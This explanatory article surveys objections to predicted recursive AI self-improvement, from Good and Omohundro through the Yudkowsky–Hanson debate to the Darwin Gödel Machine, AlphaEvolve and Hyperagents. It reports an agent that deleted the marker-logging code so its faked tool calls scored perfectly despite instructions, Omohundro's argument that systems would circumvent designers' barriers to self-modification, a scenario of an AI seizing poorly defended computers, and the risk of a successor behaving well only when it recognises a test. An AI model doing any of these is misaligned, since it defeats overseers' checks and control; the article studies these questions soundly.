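# Early objections to predicted recursive AI self-improvement

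## The prediction of self-improving AI and the steps it depends on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI make the next improvements easier or faster to obtain. Some writers expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, but the modern dispute began in 2007 and 2008, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that capable AI systems would start improving themselves. Yudkowsky added that one such system might get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. Engineers, neuroscientists, economists and other AI researchers disputed different parts of the prediction.

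The best-known early version of the prediction is a short argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in a passage quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The argument gives no rate and has no premise about the machine's goals. Good thought that designing the first such machine would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and later critics built an objection on much the same premise. His dates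 were too early. In a 1959 report quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

### Why a system would improve itself

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a reason why a machine like Good's would use its ability to design better machines. The paper claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Words such as "drive" and "want" are shorthand in this literature. The argument requires only that a system's behavior serve its goal, not that the system have feelings.

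The argument starts with a system that has a goal, can foresee the consequences of its actions and picks the actions most likely to meet the goal. Some of those actions change its own software or hardware. Unlike an ordinary action, such a change affects everything the system does afterwards. Omohundro (2008) rested the case on this permanence: "Because they last forever, these kinds of self-changes can provide huge benefits". A system that can work this out has reason to look for such changes. Since a botched change would also last, it has reason to build an accurate model of itself first.

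The word "forever" matters to Omohundro's reasoning, which is strong for a system whose goal reaches far into the future but weak for one whose task ends soon. Suppose a chess program wins half its games and aims to win as many as possible. It can give up the time for ten games to rewrite its search method, after which it will win 55 percent. With time for 1,000 games, the rewrite raises its expected wins from 500 to about 545. With time for only 50, the rewrite lowers them from 25 to 22, so the program does better to keep playing. The two options break even at 110 games.

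Omohundro did not think that designers could easily switch the tendency off. In a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considered two ways of doing it. Designers might deny the system access to its own machine code, but a system with good reason to change itself would try to get around the barrier. Or they might give it an aversion to changing its code, but it could then build a separate agent to run the improved computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old code and make its changes there.

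### Yudkowsky's claim about speed and place

None of this specifies how quickly the improvements would come. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a fast, local increase in capability. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" to mean that the increase would happen inside one AI project, which would outgrow everyone else. The nickname for this fast local takeoff was "FOOM".

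In *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky compared the self-improvement loop to investing in bonds. An investor who holds a fixed number of bonds and spends the interest earns the same amount each year, so total returns grow linearly (y = mt). An investor who reinvests the interest earns in proportion to the accumulated total, which grows exponentially (dy/dt = my). Technological progress had been roughly exponential even though the human brains producing it had stayed roughly constant, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research. He expected the loop either to peter out, because improvements failed to produce further improvements, or to run away. Growth at a pace humans could follow would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely.

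One commenter pointed out that the constant m in the equation can take any value, so the equation sets no boundary between slow and fast growth. Another noted that Yudkowsky had declined to make quantitative forecasts, and asked how he could then rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that estimating the size of a target is a different problem from predicting an exact path, and that human-speed outcomes were a very small target. But the two sides disagreed about whether the target was small. Exponential growth satisfies the equation whether the doubling time is ten years or ten hours.

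He also described a route to a fast takeoff other than recursion. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the changes it had already planned. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more machines. Even if 10,000 times the computing power gave only a tenfold speedup, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware base. This scenario assumes that the AI can get access to idle or cheap computing power, which is an assumption about the world outside the system, not about its intelligence.

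### Five claims in one prediction

Put together, the prediction contains five separate claims, and a critic can grant several of them while denying the rest.

| Claim | Main objection to it |
|---|---|
| Motive: a capable system wants to improve itself | A stronger successor would endanger the original |
| Understanding: the system can understand enough of its design to improve it | A mind cannot master its own design, and intelligence gets harder to understand as science advances |
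| Compounding: each gain helps to produce the next | Returns to intelligence and to research effort diminish |
| Thinking as the main input: better thought is what progress mostly needs | Experiments, hardware and elapsed time set the pace |
| Locality: the gains stay in one place | Improvement comes from whole economies, and gains spread |

Most critics did not challenge the claim that an AI able to improve itself would want to do so. The law professor Peter Salib challenged it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), long after the original dispute. He found only one earlier academic paper that formally investigated whether such an AI would have an incentive to improve itself, an unpublished manuscript by the economist Joshua Gans. Another late exception is *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog.

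Salib argued that smarter machines would endanger the machines that build them, applying the standard argument that they endanger people. Suppose a system that makes paper clips builds a more capable successor and gives it a copy of its own goal. If the goal covers only clips that the system itself makes, the successor's copy covers only clips that the successor makes. The two then compete for steel, and the original is the weaker competitor. Salib extended the worry to a system that rewrites its own code. He predicted that, if it were up to the systems, AI progress would pause near human level until they had solved alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its maker intends.

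Omohundro had already supplied the premise in a 2008 talk, where he warned that a self-change which subtly altered a system's goals would, by the system's present standards, spoil its whole future. He concluded that systems would change themselves carefully, whereas Salib concluded that many would not change themselves at all. Which of them is right depends on whether a system can check that its successor keeps the old goal. The answer may not matter much for the forecast, because a company can set a system to work on AI research whatever the system would do on its own. That is probably one reason the early critics raised other objections.

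The claim about understanding drew more criticism. Yudkowsky himself expected the real takeoff only when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, not just its own source code. A commenter who signed as luzr answered that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already well optimized. The AI's mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections, which might grow in complexity faster than its ability to understand them. Luzr conceded that such an AI could still build a better successor, and another reader replied that for an AI this is the same as improving itself. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a broader version of the objection, which they called the "complexity brake". They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system such as the brain,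 the harder it becomes to understand it further.

Critics of the compounding claim argued that self-improvement would meet diminishing returns, with each further unit of effort or intelligence yielding a smaller improvement than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers treated this as a serious objection in 2010. In the online discussion *Why AI may not foom*, one contributor described a hard ceiling, where a program that already runs at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Nobody knows how far below such a ceiling any AI system is. Yudkowsky accepted that physics imposes limits but thought they might be far above the human brain, and he asked why easy gains should run out at or before human level.

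Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how fast the returns to research diminish compared with how fast research effort grows, because the loop also increases that effort. Economists describe the effect of an input on an output as an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a one percent change in the input. If one percent more researchers produce 0.4 percent more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers is 0.4.

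One objection to treating thought as the main input is that even an AI that reasons superbly may have to wait for results. luzr also raised this objection, using the Large Hadron Collider to illustrate that a system can generate any number of hypotheses but still has to test them. One reply was that people greatly overestimate how many observations an effective AI would need. The economist Robin Hanson argued against locality, saying that improvement comes from many firms and inventors who trade with and copy one another. Yudkowsky later treated locality as a separable question, giving local and distributed explosions their own section in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

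The prediction depends on some of the five claims more than others. If gains spread, an intelligence explosion could still happen across an industry, and only the prediction of a local takeoff would fail. If progress depends on experiments, AI could still improve itself, but only as fast as the experiments can be run. A system that cannot understand its own design might still improve it by trial and error. But if improvements do not compound, self-improvement does not accelerate progress, which then speeds up only if people add more researchers or machines.

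### The dispute from 2008 to 2015

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the "singularity", a loose name for the period after machines overtake human intelligence. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette described a cycle in which machine generations would follow one another "in weeks or days rather than decades or years", and made fun of the people who believed in it. He mostly mocked their hope of uploading their minds and escaping death, which is a different prediction. When he addressed the cycle itself, he attacked the claim about understanding, writing that the brain's complexity "dwarfs anything we've managed to fully understand". In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected the story outright as "sweeping, dramatic, simple—and wrong". Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's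 law is named, thought the singularity unlikely ever to occur, according to a Stanford University student page, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

Hanson also wrote for that issue, and a few months later he and Yudkowsky argued the question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley describe what followed. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and his technical report in an ebook, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. By February 2015 the discussion had moved partly into computer science. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed kinds of self-improving software and the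 computational limits on them.

Mainstream AI researchers took up the question as a body once during these years. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz. They conferred by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in late February 2009. That August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They also recorded the group's suggestion that scientists tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why they felt comfortable.

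The report contains no such explanation and no count of opinions. It is good evidence that leading researchers doubted the prediction in 2009, but it doesn't show which of the five claims they doubted. Their description of an explosion, in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves, leaves out speed, so it is also unclear exactly what they were skeptical of. Five years after the panel, Selman noted in *Intelligence Explosion* that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This change concerned the pace of AI in general, and a researcher could share it while still rejecting an explosion.

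Some of the panelists had asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Seventeen years later, "recursive self-improvement" needs one just as much. In a note of July 2026, two researchers at METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities to assess their risks, wrote that everyone uses the term for feedback in which the capabilities of AI models help improve AI models, but that people disagree about how strong the feedback must be. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous growth. The METR researchers gave up the term for technical purposes and asked instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in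 which AI progress speeds up even when human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In its loosest sense, the term covers a model that makes its developers slightly faster at writing the next one, and few of the early critics would have denied that this could happen.

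## Whether a system can understand and redesign itself

A system that redesigns itself seems to need to know how it works, unlike an AI model that only speeds up its developers. In 2008 both sides of the dispute mostly assumed that self-redesign required this knowledge. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study themselves in detail "before getting in there and mucking around". Critics answered that no mind could study itself well enough. Their objection has taken several forms, from a saying about brains to theorems of mathematical logic, and each needs its own answer.

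### The saying about simple brains

According to an old saying often attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, they would be too simple to understand it. The saying assumes that a mind's ability to understand can never catch up with its own complexity, which nobody has shown.

The objection also assumes that one mind must understand the whole system at once. No single person knows every circuit in a modern processor, yet teams improve processors by dividing them into parts, writing down how the parts fit together and testing the result. An AI system could work the same way, keeping notes and assigning copies of itself to separate parts.

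Partial self-knowledge can also be enough for a particular job. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006. It continuously inferred a model of its own body and used the model to recover after damage. The model had to cover the shape of the robot's body but not the workings of its inference software.

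### A description that fits inside the system

A second argument is that a system does not have room for a complete model of itself. Such a model has to represent every part of the system, including the model, so it must contain a model of itself, which must contain another, without end. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats a related difficulty as a basic problem for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about: its models have to fit inside the world they describe.

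For programs, the regress is easy to avoid. This line of Python prints its own source code, character for character:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap in it. The last instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The line stores the template once but uses it twice, as the pattern and as the text that fills the gap, so it doesn't need an infinite series of copies. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can be rebuilt in this way to obtain its own source code and compute with it. In practice, a program can open the file that contains it.

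To redesign itself, a system does not need to store a complete copy of its own memory or run a full simulation of itself. A memory of a billion bits cannot hold an exact copy of itself and anything else. A system also cannot, in general, predict its own next decision by fully simulating itself, because the simulation would have to run a simulation too. But a programmer who wants to improve a program needs its source code, not a record of every state the machine passes through.

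The better version of the objection is that a system can hold a description of itself without understanding it. A line of Python that prints its own source code holds a perfect description of itself but can do nothing with it except print it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes this difference measurable by defining a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance it can reach at each amount of computational work, given a fixed allowance of outside information. A system with little grasp may still succeed by "grind", a great deal of computational work. If one system finds an improvement to its code after ten attempts and another needs a million, the first has a far better grasp of how to improve its code, even though both have the same access to their source code. Understanding then becomes a matter of degree, and the objection becomes a claim about how much work a system needs to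 improve itself.

Current AI systems may have great difficulty understanding and redesigning themselves. Language models turned out much as the commenter luzr had expected. A model can read the short program that runs it, and its billions of learned coefficients are trivial to copy, but working out from the coefficients which ones to change, and how, is very hard for people and machines alike. Developers mostly avoid the problem by training the model, which means making many small adjustments that reduce a measured error. They can do this without knowing what most of the coefficients do.

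### What undecidability rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a theorem that appears to pose a problem for any system meant to check rewrites of itself. He showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem covers properties such as "never issues an unsafe command" and "solves more problems than the old version".

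The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a perfect checker for unsafe commands existed, it could be used to decide this. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P silently and then issues an unsafe command if P stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do for every P.

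The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, which mathematicians and engineers produce all the time. A self-improving system doesn't need to judge arbitrary programs. It can write its new code in a style that makes proofs easy and discard any candidate it can't analyze. It would lose some good changes this way, but it could still improve itself.

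Chip design provides an example. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for searching for better programs, proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The modified circuit had to pass a check that it still worked correctly before the change went into the design of an upcoming chip. Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because a circuit has finitely many possible states and a computer can in principle check them all, although this may take too long.

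A more practical difficulty is stating what to prove. The claim "this change makes the system a better programmer" lacks the precision of "these two circuits give the same outputs." *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets an AI coding agent run tests. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. No theory predicts such effects well enough to support a proof.

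This difficulty kept the Gödel machine theoretical. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2003 as a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no one found a feasible version until capable language models arrived. The systems that then took up the idea used tests instead of proofs.

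### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when a system has to prove that its successor reasons correctly. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), but they did not regard it as a reason to think self-improvement impossible. They wanted to design agents that would approve successors with the same goals, generation after generation, like repeating tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails.

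1. Agent A acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It constructs its proofs in a formal theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference.
2. A considers building agent B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule and uses the same theory.
3. A cannot check B's future actions one by one. If it could work them all out in advance, it would hardly need B. It does know that B will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
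4. So A knows that if B acts, then T proves the action safe. To approve B, it needs to know that if B acts, the action *is* safe. The missing link is the principle "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
5. A has to prove this principle in T, because T is the only theory it uses.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the last step. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", for some statement S, then T also proves S. A can therefore establish the principle for a given action only when it can prove the action safe without B's help. No consistent theory of this kind can include the principle for all statements. If T did, it would include "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1.

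Löb's proof uses the same kind of self-reference as the self-printing program. Let L be the statement "if T proves L, then S". Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S", and reason inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together, these give a proof of S, so S is true by the assumption. T has therefore proved that if T proves L, then S, which is L itself. Since T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and so it proves S.

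An agent can get around the theorem by using a stronger theory than its successor. Let T1 be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T, but this successor cannot approve another agent that uses T. An agent that starts with a hundred such layers can have a line of a hundred successors, but the last cannot approve any further successor by this method. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although a self-improving system is supposed to get better at reasoning.

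The obstacle arises when A gives B the power to approve actions, so one reply is to leave that power with a fixed proof checker in A. If the checker examines each proof that B finds, nobody has to show in advance that B's proofs will be sound. But the checker's logic can then never improve, and every important decision has to pass through it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways of avoiding the obstacle in their models, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

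Another reply is to give up certainty, since Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove but not how confident an agent may be. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches the first basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

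Proof is attractive because small risks add up when a system relies on rewrites that are only probably safe. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the system's goals, the chance that a thousand rewrites in a row all go well is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A valid proof would carry no such risk as long as its assumptions about the machine and the world were true, but a false assumption could cause the same error in every generation.

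The Löbian obstacle is a weak objection to the forecast of self-improving AI. It stops only systems that require proof before making a change, and a system or company that accepts testing instead can go ahead. It is stronger as a warning that a rapidly changing system may have no guarantee of keeping its goals.

### Improvement without much understanding

All these arguments assume that a system must understand its design to improve it. Evolution is an old counterexample, since natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, although it took a very long time. In AI, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own rules of thumb in the early 1980s. A much better test came in 2025, when researchers had language models that could write working code.

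The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a single coding agent, a simple Python program through which a language model could run commands and overwrite files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyzes logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well. The system discards children that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

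After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python software projects. The starting agent solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the agents gained a tool for replacing one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and they began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

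To find out where the gains came from, the researchers also ran the system with parts removed.

| Version of the Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
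| No archive, only the latest agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that test, the starting agent made all the changes, and better agents never took over. The score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 in the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. Roughly three-fifths of the gain therefore needed no recursion. The rest suggests that the agents did get better at modifying agents, as does the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3 percent in the full system and 32.5 percent when the starting agent made all the changes.

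Nearly half of the rewrites, even in the full system, left an agent that could not edit code, which also shows how little the agents understood. The system improved anyway, because testing a broken agent took only a few runs. The search still had some guidance, since the language model had learned a great deal about programming from human work and each change began with a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore good evidence that a system can improve itself with poor and partial understanding, but not that it can do so with none.

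Much of the system stayed fixed. The language model's weights and the benchmarks never changed, and people had written the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite the scripts for training their own models, but left this for future work because of the computing power it would take. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

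The new designs also carried over unevenly to other models. The best SWE-bench agent, which evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

### AlphaEvolve and its effect on its own models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind also announced in May 2025, improves programs that people choose for it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator, a program that scores candidate programs. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a pool for further modification.

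In mathematics, this method found improvements that human experts had missed. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports results for 54 sizes of matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 cases and improved on it in 14. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Such problems suit the system well because a computer can count the multiplications and check the answer exactly.

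AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of Google models it runs on. It sped up an important matrix operation in Gemini's architecture by 23 percent, which according to Google DeepMind reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures suggest that the operation accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Google Cloud adds that a better way of scheduling tasks, also found by AlphaEvolve, recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. In both cases AI made the production of AI slightly more efficient, but a shorter training time does not in itself make a model better at finding further savings.

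AlphaEvolve itself does not change during a search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that it uses the existing abilities of its language models without training them on the problem. The evaluator also stays fixed, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that in mathematical work the user typically provides it. AlphaEvolve weakens the objection by showing that search and testing can beat expert designs, but it adds little to the case for recursive self-improvement.

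### Changing the method of improvement

A system that always searches for improvements with the same method may run out of improvements that method can find. Researchers have therefore tried to make the method itself open to change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next change.

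The Darwin Gödel Machine only partly meets this condition. Its agents got better at modifying code, but a handcrafted procedure written for programming tasks still determined what they worked on. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into a single program that the system could edit in full. This brought no advantage on programming, where scores on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the older system's.

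The advantage appeared in other fields. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write the reward function, or scoring rule, used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs, and higher scores are better.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
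| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the modifying part held fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system clearly beat the version whose modifying part stayed fixed. Its lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that it automated work that engineers had otherwise done by hand. The rise from zero on paper decisions also exaggerates the progress. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, not because the language model knew nothing about papers.

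The researchers then tested whether the improved method of improvement would work in a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They took modifying agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a better grader. These agents achieved substantial gains, while the original modifying agent had a median gain of zero. The system's additions to itself included a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed. This is the most direct evidence in the group that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But the initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so some of the transferred skill may have been knowing how to fix such problems.

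Here too, the language model was frozen and the evaluation procedure was fixed. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Sunehag's criterion requires more than they measured, because each successor in a line must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed.

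Other systems have made different parts changeable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, because the agent with the best score does not always produce the best descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that nearly all the systems that change their own prompts, tools or code evolve one component and freeze the rest, and that a large share of their gains comes from better engineering "rather than from anything recursive".

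### When there is no cheap test

All these successes depended on a test that was quick, used few resources and was outside the system's control. Burtsev (2026) argues more generally in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a gain in research ability leads to further improvement only to the extent that it survives evaluation and reaches the successor system. Even a highly autonomous system may therefore contribute little to the next generation if its proposals fail evaluation.

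One experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how a test can go wrong. The language model sometimes faked tool use by writing out an invented command and result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. Their scoring program looked for markers that the software inserted whenever the model really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the call was fake. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model still faked tool calls, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Agents tampered with the test in this way more often when they could see the scoring code.

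The researchers caught the trick by reading the code, which becomes harder when the changes are many and complicated. Some of the most important qualities also have no quick test. Measuring whether a program runs faster takes seconds, but finding out whether an AI has better judgment about which research to pursue might take months or years. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, as in the paper-decision task, which scores agreement with past acceptance decisions rather than the quality of a review. A system may then improve only on the substitute measure.

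A system could also try to improve its tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes research agents that repeatedly strengthen the criteria they use to judge their own output. But the system then needs a way to tell whether the new criteria are better than the old ones, and at some point it relies on a standard it has not checked. This resembles the Löbian obstacle, without the formal logic.

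Goals are harder to test than skills. Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a successor fails less than once in a thousand cases, and the result holds only for cases like those they tried. A more capable successor will probably meet situations that its tests did not include, and if it can recognize a test, it can behave well there whatever its goals are. Neither proof nor testing can yet establish whether a successor will keep its predecessor's goals, which Omohundro's careful self-improver and Salib's reluctant one both need to know.

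## The "complexity brake" and whether progress requires understanding the mind

A system can improve itself by trial and error only if it is already fairly capable, and someone has to build that first system. In October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that nobody would build a machine with human-level intelligence by 2045, because science would not understand the mind well enough by then. Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, was a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted the singularity for 2045.

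### The argument and what it covers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed the argument premise by premise in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Its reconstruction, slightly condensed, follows.

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware. A faster computer only runs today's programs sooner.
2. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from an equivalent that engineers build from scratch.
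3. Neuroscience will not provide the understanding by 2045. This would take a massive acceleration, but discoveries come irregularly and each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it.
4. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem. A scan shows how the parts are arranged, but a working model also requires knowing how they behave.
5. Engineers will not build an equivalent from scratch by 2045 either. AI research is far from this goal, shows no exponential improvement and runs into the same growing complexity.
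6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045, and neither will the singularity.

The complexity brake supports both the premise about neuroscience and the one about AI research. Allen and Greaves explained it by comparing the brain with a computer, in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so an engineer who understands one understands the rest. But evolution and experience have shaped each circuit of the brain separately, so neuroscientists find more variation to explain the closer they look.

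Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers offered Isaac Newton as a counterexample, saying he had made a hopelessly complex world simple. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both readers may be right. Newton's successors had more open questions than his predecessors but could predict the motion of the planets far better, so a growing list of questions does not show that useful knowledge is growing more slowly.

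AI Impacts similarly criticized the article for giving no measure of how fast brain science or AI is advancing or how far either has to go. Without those measures, calling progress "slow" and the goal "far" is not enough to estimate a date.

The article is also inconsistent about whether understanding is necessary. In the reconstruction, understanding is one of three routes to the software, but one of the extracts in *Existential risk from AI* makes it a requirement: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". If this is true, the other two routes are not alternatives to understanding.

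All of this concerns the arrival of human-level AI. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, and the brake as they stated it applies to human scientists. To turn it into an objection to recursive self-improvement, a critic must also assume that AI systems, too, could improve AI only by understanding cognition, and that the difficulty would grow faster than the systems' capacity for research. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the last. If each advance also doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month, advances come at a steady pace. If it triples that amount, each advance takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Progress slows only if research capacity less than doubles with each advance.

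### Two forerunners from 2008

In his 2008 essay, Nordmann had already objected to applying Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, to the cognitive sciences. One of his examples was the brain-machine interface, through which people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. Enthusiasts projected that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that a true link between mind and machine would require much more knowledge of how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain.

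The enthusiasts' date was too early, but Nordmann overestimated how much researchers needed to understand. In August 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute, about 40 percent of the speed of ordinary conversation, through electrodes in her brain. The team knew where to place the electrodes and had trained a neural network to turn the signals into speech sounds, but it had no full theory of how the brain produces speech.

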